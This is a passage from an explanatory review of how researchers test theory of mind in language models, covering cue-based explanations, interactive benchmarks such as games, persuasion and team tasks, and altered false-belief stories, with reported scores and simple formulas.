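Their second reason is that children show an understanding of other minds well before they pass. In one study, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been away when it was put there. Younger children pretend, follow other people's gaze and imitate actions that someone intended but did not complete.

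Both reasons mainly concern how to interpret failure. Bloom and German say that success remains informative, and that a chimpanzee's passing "would be big news", so their paper supports scepticism about language models less than its title suggests. Their confidence in success makes sense for a two-year-old or a chimpanzee, which has few ways to pass without theory of mind, but a language model has more. Trott and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on over 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of ten.

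### Morgan's canon and its opposite

In their letter, Pang and colleagues apply these lessons to Kosinski's study. They begin with Morgan's canon, the old recommendation to explain animal behaviour by "lower" mental faculties instead of "higher" ones where possible. They concede that the canon may lack justification, but they also see a danger in association-blindness, the habit of overlooking what a respondent could do by learned association. Learning by association doesn't require a sophisticated mind, they point out, since simple electronic circuits can do it.

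The people who write training text and rate models' answers have theory of mind. Pang and colleagues argue that a model could reproduce the patterns this ability leaves in their language without having the ability itself. They also think developers probably trained or engineered newer models explicitly to solve such tasks, because scores jumped so suddenly. The jump is weak evidence for this, since scores can rise a good deal without such training. Trott and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance, while the largest base model got 60.4% right.

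Pang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on what developers did. A model that had learned the pattern of false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, as long as the story looks familiar. Making the container transparent, for example, lets the character see what is inside, which changes the right answer but few of the words. Pang and colleagues also ask for tasks that are new in their whole pattern as well as their details, and for a cumulative case built on several kinds of evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) goes further and recommends studying how models process information internally, because the difficulty affects behavioural tests in general.

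### People use cues too

People can't perceive beliefs directly, so every attribution of a belief starts from cues. Someone who concludes that Sean is mistaken, for example, relies on what Sean did and what happened while he was out. Hu, Sosa and Ullman include a fairly direct route from observable features to judgements among the serious accounts of how people attribute beliefs.

Some apparent mindreading in adults may not involve thinking about minds. In an experiment that Heyes describes, people had to count the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower and less accurate when a human figure in the room faced only some of the dots, so they seemed to be automatically working out what the figure could see. But the effect was just as strong when experimenters replaced the figure with an arrow. Both probably just drew people's attention to one side of the room.

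This doesn't show that people solve false-belief stories in the same way. In Trott and colleagues' study, people chose correctly 82.7% of the time, and GPT-3's predictions did not fully account for their answers. People were therefore doing something beyond what GPT-3 had learned from language statistics, although a better model might capture more of it. Still, if people rely partly on cues, evidence that a model uses cues doesn't by itself count against it. The sceptic has to show that the model uses nothing else, or that its cues fail where people's succeed.

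### When using cues becomes tracking beliefs

Perner's rule covers a person who looks or doesn't look. Suppose a sceptic extends it to people who fall asleep, get a phone call, read a label or hear a lie, and uses it to predict what they will say and whom they will warn as well as where they will search. With ten ways of gaining or missing information and ten kinds of behaviour, a set of separate rules would need 100 links. A system that used the ten cues to update one record of what Sean takes to be true, and based every prediction on that record, would need only 20. But such a record does much of what we expect a representation of Sean's belief to do.

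This is essentially Bennett's point about complexity. It is weaker for language models than for chimpanzees, because a model with billions of parameters may have room for many separate links. A tester can still look for the difference by introducing a new way of gaining information. A model with a single record should be able to use it for every kind of prediction, while a model with separate links may succeed at one prediction and fail at another.

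Heyes favours an intermediate possibility called minimal theory of mind, proposed by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly. An animal with minimal theory of mind keeps track of where an agent last encountered an object and expects the agent to act as if the object were still there. This covers the case of Sean's book, but not a belief about something that has never existed, such as a monster under the bed. Butterfill and Apperly count it as a form of mindreading, but Heyes notes that one could restate its principles as rules about behaviour. Whether to call what such a system does "cue integration" or "mental-state attribution" is therefore partly a choice of words.

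Zhong and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that relying on cues need not be a fault. They trained models by reinforcement learning on data without the shortcuts, and the models improved by basing their reasoning on cues that determine the answer, namely certain keywords and changes of state.

### What a cue account has to predict

A sceptic can explain any correct answer after the fact by saying that the model only combined some cues. Heyes makes a similar complaint about animal research, where sceptics propose whatever behavioural rules they can imagine, often with no evidence that any animal uses them. She wants rival explanations to draw on known processes of attention, memory and learning, and to predict different results. The arrow experiment was a good test by this standard, because the arrow should have had no such effect if people had been working out what the figure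 saw.

In an older study, two chimpanzees learned to trust a trainer who had been in the room while someone hid food over one who had been outside and was only guessing. In the next test, both trainers stayed in the room, but the guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees again preferred the trainer who had seen the food being hidden, but in the first five they did no better than chance. They had probably learned a new cue during the test, since an animal that understood why the first trainer was reliable should have done well from the start.

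Explaining a language model's choices by cues is useful only if researchers specify, before the test, the cue and the wrong answer it would produce. The suggestion that the verb "thinks" makes models favour an object's old location meets this standard, and experimenters have tested it.

Even a predicted error can have another cause. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many errors on altered false-belief stories come from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, as Kosinski suspected for stories about a transparent bag. The tester should therefore also ask whether a person standing in front of such a bag could tell what was in it. If the model answers yes but still predicts that Sam will believe the label, the familiar story pattern becomes a much better explanation of the mistake.

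## The case for judging models by how they act on others' beliefs

The arguments so far concern a model's answers to questions about Sean or Sam. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should look instead at what a model does when it deals with another agent itself. They think a model can predict other agents correctly and then fail to use that prediction when it chooses its own action.

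When a person correctly predicts what someone will do, testers can usually take it as a good sign of what else that person can do. In Wimmer and Perner's study, the children who knew where a character would search could usually also work out how he would deceive a rival. Riemer and colleagues think that testers cannot yet assume the same of language models. They point to early work on GPT-4, in which the model gave convincing explanations of its answers that had little to do with how it had reached them.

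### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer and colleagues give one formula for literal theory of mind (predicting another agent) and one for functional theory of mind (adapting to it). Suppose the other agent makes the moves a₁ to a_T over T rounds, and the model predicts â₁ to â_T. The literal loss is

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

The function φ picks out the feature of the moves that the tester wants to compare, and D measures how far the predicted feature is from the real one. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves as they are, and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. But φ could also pick out the beliefs or desires behind the moves, so the definition also covers questions about what Sean thinks.

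Functional theory of mind is a matter of regret, meaning the reward that a model misses by not responding to its partner in the best way:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best response to this partner would have earned.

In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a model that chooses its moves at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points per round. Always playing paper would earn 1 point per round. Random play therefore has an average regret of 1 point per round, or 100 over 100 rounds, even if the model correctly predicts rock every time.

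Riemer and colleagues argue that theory of mind should help a player deal with the opponent it actually has. Random play, which a game theorist might defend because no opponent can exploit it, instead protects a player against the worst possible opponent. A fixed habit doesn't help a player adapt to its actual opponent either. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. A model that always plays paper then has a regret of 0, 1 or 2 per round, respectively, which averages to 1, the same as random play.

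The experiments used opponents of this kind for 100 rounds. The table compares four language models with a simple learning program that records past moves and rewards.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
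| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLAMA-2 70B Chat earned about 0.14 points per round, but it would have earned 0.88 if it had played the best reply to its own predictions. LLAMA-2 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would play.

Some of the gap between predicting and acting also comes from how the testers obtained the predictions. They had Mixtral continue a record of the game, which is close to what language models do in training. When they asked Mixtral a question instead, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. The gap would have looked much smaller if they had used only questions.

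By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which learned to reason at length before answering, played slightly better than the table-based program but predicted its opponent's moves much less well than the older models did. It also struggled with some partners that reacted to its moves. In rock, paper, scissors against a tit-for-tat partner, its regret was 0.906 per round, compared with the program's 0.224. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting well nor playing well implies the other. If so, a model that does well on a test of prediction may do badly on a test of action, or the reverse, and the test of action is not simply a harder version of the test of prediction.

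### Knowing that Mary is unaware

Similar inconsistencies appear in very short stories. In one from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
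- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

There are 1,147 such stories, and none uses a word like "sees" or "thinks" to draw attention to what Mary knows. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The revised study covers 21 models, the newest of which is GPT-5.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
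| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15.3% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o usually called Mary's decision unreasonable, probably because it based its answer on the mould rather than on what she knew. Its written reasoning about another story shows the same mistake. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety, and predicted that they would call animal control instead of offering to help carry the box.

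The models did better when the prompt reminded them of their own answer about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got 96.9% of the behaviour questions and 84.1% of the judgements right. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. Claude could evidently use the fact that Mary was unaware, but often failed to do so without a reminder.

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) had found the same weakness by asking models to choose whom to help. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket, and both men plan to use the suit soon. Owen needs to be told where it is. GPT-4 answered 93% of the ordinary belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 50% of the time. Guessing would have scored 26%, and people scored 90%. When the prompt included a hint that the information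 concerned an object's location, or a statement of where Owen would look, the models scored much closer to people.

These results support part of Riemer and colleagues' case by showing that a correct answer about a belief need not affect a model's next answer. But they don't fully test functional theory of mind, because the models are still predicting someone else's behaviour (Mary's) or picking from a list (Owen or Nathan). The word "reasonable" is also slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a sensible decision with a bad result. However, Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do.

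### Choosing the same word as a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word without communicating. The task is named after Schelling points, choices that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to find them obvious.

In one scenario, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", in an order shuffled separately for each player. The first two words belong to one profession each, "stitches" has something to do with both, and "bicycle" has nothing to do with either. Which word they should choose depends on what they know:

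- **Each knows the other's profession.** They should choose "stitches", because it is the only word that connects the two professions.
- **Only the tailor knows the other's profession.** They should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric or to look for a word that would suit a tailor, so the tailor has to choose the surgeon's word.
- **Neither knows the other's profession.** They should choose "bicycle", because a word that seems obvious to a surgeon may mean nothing special to an unknown partner.

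The prompts also tell each player what the other knows. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios, each under the three conditions and with three prompts. They asked only for a word in one prompt, told the model to think step by step in another, and told it to consider what the other player knew in the third. This made 90 games per model and 1,260 in all.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions, with every prompt. It had trouble when neither player knew the other's profession, unless it was prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models, which ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, succeeded in only about 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other. These games usually failed because the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one. When neither player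 knew the other's profession, at least one of them usually chose the word for its own profession.

This is also a forced choice, among four words, but it has advantages over Sean's box and basket as evidence. Both players have to choose correctly, and two players picking at random would both pick the expected word in only one game out of 16. The four words also stay the same while the right choice changes, so no fixed strategy works throughout. Always picking the shared word succeeds only in the first condition, always picking the odd one out succeeds only in the last, and players who always pick the word for their own profession never match. To do well in every condition, a model has to respond to who knows what, and it has no familiar story about moved objects to guide it.

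Cue integration could still produce good results, because the prompt states what each player knows and a model might link "they do not know who you are" directly to the partner's word. When only the tailor is informed, the tailor's choice is the real test. We learn very little from the surgeon's choice, because a surgeon who gave no thought to the partner would choose "scalpel" anyway.

The study is small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it generated the scenarios. The study also had no human comparison, so nobody knows how often two people would settle on "bicycle". Gemini's difficulty in that condition is therefore weak evidence of a gap between its abilities and ours.

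### Making somebody believe something

Another way to test functional theory of mind is to have a model get someone else to believe something. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room. A model can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers and change their properties, but it can't persuade anyone by talking to them. For this goal, it could bring Liam and Ava to the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava to another room. Harder goals involve what one person believes about another's belief, or several beliefs at once.

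The June 2026 study tested six models and 40 people on 600 tasks, with each person doing 15. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to do better than the people. Its success rate varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

Slater and colleagues also wrote a question version of every task, to compare acting with answering on the same goals. In this version, the model reads about events that produce the required beliefs and answers questions about them. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions and 34% of the acting versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% and 48%, respectively.

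GPT-5 showed no such gap, scoring 77% on questions and 80% on actions. Its answers were also a poor guide to its actions. It achieved the goal in 82% of tasks where it answered the questions correctly and 73% of tasks where it got a question wrong. A tester who used only the questions would have underestimated GPT-5 on 74 tasks.

These people never resist or act on their own initiative, unlike the targets in a persuasion game called MindGames. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the game to compare OpenAI's o3 with people. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals, for instance on AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target does not know four of them.

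The game is hard because telling the target everything doesn't work. The target starts out preferring a proposal other than the persuader's, and would prefer a third if it knew all nine facts. It will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

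In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and changed its mind only when the facts justified it. In the second, people played the target using preferences the experimenters assigned them. In the third, people used their own preferences. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
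|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Some of the later figures come from few games (only 18 for the 94%), and o3's lead over people in the hidden condition was not statistically significant in either experiment with human targets. Each result with the bot comes from about 200 games. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), the first study to use the game, found that people also beat an earlier model, o1-preview.

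A formula for random play helps to interpret o3's 6%. If a persuader picks n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of disclosing neither of the two harmful facts. The second is the chance of disclosing both useful facts when choosing from the remaining seven. The product peaks at 7.5% when n is 6. Against the bot in the hidden condition, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game, so it did no better than a persuader who picked about that many at random. People disclosed only 2.5 facts but asked more questions, 6.1 per game to o3's 4.7.

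### Working in a team

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as agents that have to cooperate in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For instance, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the testers ask each agent what the others know, so the study measures literal and functional theory of mind on the same tasks.

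The benchmark, published in May 2026, has 300 tasks, half of them in a "hard" set. On single runs, the seven models completed about 5% of the hard tasks on average, but they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly. No model succeeded in all three runs of any hard task it attempted, though that is a stricter standard than the 45% figure, which doesn't require repeated success.

The choice of tasks matters too. An AI agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, most of which leading models had already failed (90% for the hard set, 80% for the standard set). On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of runs but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro also acted better than it answered. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The large gap on the hard set therefore does not show that models generally know more about their partners than they can use.

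The failures are more informative than the scores. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, the only agent that knew which table was the right one tried to message a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to a partner it could reach. A question about beliefs would not reveal either mistake, because a model may be able to say that its partner doesn't know about the table and still fail to tell that partner.

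Newer models do not always handle such situations better. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a game in which one player gives hints that a teammate should understand but an eavesdropper should not. It adapts two classic psychology experiments to the game. The leading reasoning models of mid-2025 did significantly worse on these experiments than older models.

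### Failures with other causes

A model may understand its partner and still fail an interactive test because it plans badly, loses track of a long record or misreads the rules. Interactive tests tend to have more of these auxiliary demands than short stories do. One way to check whether they caused a failure is to give the model the information it was supposed to infer through theory of mind. If it still fails, the cause is something other than theory of mind.

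Riemer and colleagues ran this check on Llama-3 70B by telling it the opponent's actual next move. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.238 per round, almost three times that of the table-based program. A player that knows rock is coming doesn't need theory of mind to choose paper, so Llama's problem must have been more basic. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, its regret fell from about 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.25 when the researchers removed either the list of payoffs or the record of earlier rounds. They think the main cause is difficulty with reasoning over long inputs. Their results are therefore good evidence that models may not act on their predictions, but don't do much to show that the models lacked theory of mind.

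In MindGames, o3's success rose from 6% to 65% when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. This suggests that it was good at working out which facts to disclose but had trouble finding out what it needed to know and then using it. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies, whereas people can also treat beliefs as causes of behaviour and plan how to change them. But they acknowledge that limits on planning or working memory, or the bot's unusual way of talking, could produce the same results. A model that has learned mostly from cooperative conversations may expect its partner to volunteer information.

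The human scores are another reason for caution. People persuaded the bot in only 29% of hidden games, even though they certainly have theory of mind, so one failure by a model is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Successes with other causes

A model can also act well without reasoning about beliefs. In the hidden games against people with assigned preferences, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it disclosed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of these games. The gap is partly because the bot kept to its first choice whenever two proposals seemed equally good, while a person might go along with the persuader. Even so, o3 probably relied a good deal on general persuasive strategies, such as offering plenty of information or reusing familiar arguments.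 The results for human persuaders were similar. They succeeded in 34% of their hidden games but would have persuaded the bot in 2%. Persuading somebody is therefore not good evidence of theory of mind in a model or a person.

The table-based program adapts to its opponent better than most of the language models did, so it does well by the functional definition. This raises a deeper problem, because the program only keeps track of moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence. They use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, and say that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of anyone's mind. In their view, the term should refer to the problem an agent can solve rather than how it solves it, especially since methods with and without such a model can produce the same behaviour.

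This standard makes sense for a company deciding whether to let a model negotiate or work in a team, since the company cares mainly about what the model will do. But it doesn't settle whether the model attributes beliefs. A sceptic who thinks cues could explain a correct answer about Sean can say the same about a correct move in a game, and will often be right if the game is as simple as rock, paper, scissors.

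The better tests of action are harder to explain that way. To give Liam a false belief, GPT-5 had to start from the belief and find a series of events that would produce it. A habit of finishing familiar stories would not be enough for that. GPT-5 may have needed only minimal theory of mind, keeping track of what each person had last seen, but its 80% score is much better evidence of that ability than another correct choice between a box and a basket would be.

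## What failures on altered stories show

A tester can find out whether a model depends on a familiar story by changing a detail that affects what the character knows, as Pang and colleagues suggested. Researchers disagree about what failure on the altered story shows.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

In February 2023, Ullman took Kosinski's story about Sam and the mislabelled bag and changed what the bag was made of. He gave the altered story to the version of GPT-3.5 that had done best in Kosinski's first study.

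| | Kosinski's story | Ullman's alteration |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Holds popcorn but has the label "chocolate" | The same, but of transparent plastic |
| What Sam can see | Only the label | The label and the popcorn |
| What Sam does | Finds the bag for the first time and reads the label | The same |
| What she believes is in the bag | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |

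GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag weren't even consistent. When it completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, popcorn led chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported that it chose chocolate here too. He later traced the difference to an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences. With the space, chocolate led by 53% to 39%.

He made seven other alterations, some of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box before going to work. The table shows how likely the model was to give the wrong answer about what the character believes.

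| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | Chest | 94% |
| The cat is on the basket and then on the box, and John looks around the room | Basket | 97% |
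| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

The last of these looks especially damaging, because Mark knows where he put the cat. But Ullman's version also has a sentence saying that neither man knows what happened in the room while he was away. This is an odd thing to write about Mark, and a reader might take it as a hint that somebody else has since moved the cat.

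Ullman argues that one such failure should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails at 213 × 261. It would be silly to say it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because a general method would also solve the harder problem. The argument holds as long as the altered question is hard only for respondents that lack the general method.

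### GPT-4 and the other stories

Ullman had altered only two stories. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) wrote up to four alterations of each of Kosinski's stories to measure the models' abilities more fully. The title of their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.

They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, among other models, and listed the possible answers in the prompt. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects. It got 83.3% right when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them.

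An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models did worse. People seldom write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising ending. Newer models are trained to be helpful, which may lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that nobody needs to read. A third possibility is that the older model's answers depended less on the characters' beliefs. In both alterations the right answer is where the object really is, so a model that always named the real location would score 100%.

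### Stories chosen because a model fails them

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for difficult stories. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. Characters can also watch in secret, or miss an event because they are distracted. After each action the program updates its record of what each character knows, so it can work out the right answers without a language model.

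It looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It adds three actions at a time, asks the model questions about the unfinished story s, and calculates a cost:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and h(s) is a penalty of at most 0.1 for stories that are unlikely to have the required number of people and events when finished. The program keeps extending the stories with the lowest combined value, and can try 50 candidates for each story it produces.

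GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on the resulting stories, and Llama-3.1-70B as low as 0%. These widely quoted figures are each model's score on the worst of 18 kinds of story. On the easiest kinds, the models scored 77% and 75%. On a random sample of 1,000 belief questions, GPT-4o got 61% right and Llama got 57%. The sample covered all kinds of story, and the program had chosen the stories to be hard for the model being tested.

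Selection alone can produce a very low score. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the story, and each story comes with five questions. The chance that it gets at most two right for a given story is only 5.8%. But if a tester tries 50 stories, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 95%

A tester who kept only the worst story would therefore almost always report a score of 40% or less for a model that is right 80% of the time.

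But stories chosen to defeat one model were also hard for others, so bad luck doesn't explain all the failures. GPT-4o scored 68% on the stories chosen to defeat Llama, not much better than its 61% on those chosen to defeat GPT-4o. People didn't find the stories confusing. In a check of 100 questions, their answers matched the program's 99% of the time.

The models' problem may not have been with beliefs. About half of the questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, for instance because everyone knows where Anne is. GPT-4o got only 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters' beliefs could differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble keeping track of events in general. The models may also have expected characters' beliefs to differ when they didn't. If the problem was tracking events, the low scores are weak evidence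 about whether a model can attribute a belief when it has understood what happened.

### Reasoning models on new alterations

Models that reason at length before answering do better on some alterations but not others. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested them on new stories based on Ullman's principles, since the models might have seen his stories during training. An answer earned full marks only if the reasoning was also right. The columns below show averages over eight, four and two prompts, so small differences aren't meaningful.

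| Model | Mislabelled containers | Transparent containers, or "on" instead of "in" | Character told about the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 25% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-3-mini | 88% | 0% | 100% |

The scores in the middle column are very low. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues doubt that Claude was just following a familiar pattern. They think the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's own words seem to fit the familiar-pattern explanation at least as well. But Claude can't have been following the pattern in all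 of its answers, because it responded correctly to the other alterations.

It is also not certain that "the chest" is wrong. People who come home for a flower may well look first where they left it and only then notice it on the suitcase.

The mistakes Claude made without reasoning were easier to correct. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked "Why?", it corrected its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not do so reliably. This is plausible, although "Why?" may also serve as a hint that the answer was wrong.

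### How people do on the same alterations

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving similar alterations to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did badly, as in the earlier studies, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. According to Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, transparent containers were among the alterations people found difficult.

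People still did significantly better than the models, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out. But the gap was smaller than it would have been if people had got everything right. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) write in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that it is unsettled whether this kind of fragility distinguishes models from people.

A model's mistake is weaker evidence if people also score poorly on the item. The earlier example where Sean falls asleep assumed that a model that attributes beliefs would get 95% of such items right, so a wrong answer favoured cue integration by 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1. If the items are so confusing that such a model would get only half of them right, the ratio falls to 0.80/0.50, or 1.6 to 1, and a wrong answer is hardly evidence at all. Testers therefore need human scores for each alteration, not just an average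 across them.

### What else an altered story demands

Hu and colleagues argue that altered stories often add auxiliary demands, such as understanding transparency, which Kosinski mentioned. Other alterations make a story longer or add characters and unfamiliar words. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank argued in 2024 that auxiliary demands can hide the abilities of smaller language models, much as Bloom and German had argued about young children.

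Written stories create a further difficulty because readers usually assume that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason, whereas a child watching a puppet show can ignore whatever seems unimportant. If a story about the transparent bag adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside, a reader may think she has to rely on the label.

Hu and colleagues found a less contrived example among the stories by Shapira and colleagues. A hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". A newly hired engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. She then reads the label. The intended answer is that she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody in the story will be confused, most obviously the engineer.

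A model that answers "video files" for this reason is responding to what a writer would normally mean by "yet" or "confusingly", which in ordinary conversation would be a sign of pragmatic competence. People may be better at ignoring such hints when they suspect a trick question. This explanation is easy to test by deleting both words and seeing whether the score improves. But it can't account for every failure, since Ullman's phone call to John contains no comparable hint and GPT-3.5 still got it wrong.

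### Supplying the missing steps

Pi and colleagues looked for the point at which models go wrong by adding one piece of information at a time. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted with her find, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (June 2023) on 14 such scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario 20 times.

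| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

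Guessing would give 50%, so the first scores show a strong bias towards the label. Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and it helped about as much when she looked before reading the label. Adding that she recognised the contents was the only change that improved scores greatly.

The last two rows are controls. The label version is as long as the successful one and differs by only a word or two, so the extra length can't explain GPT-4's 90%. Merely mentioning something going on in Anna's mind can't explain it either, because "visualises" does that too.

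Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to a familiar pattern. It solved 11 of the 14 scenarios when the story supplied the missing step, even though Pi's versions were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the ones it failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly did much better on the mouldy chips item when the prompt included a reminder that Mary was unaware of the mould.

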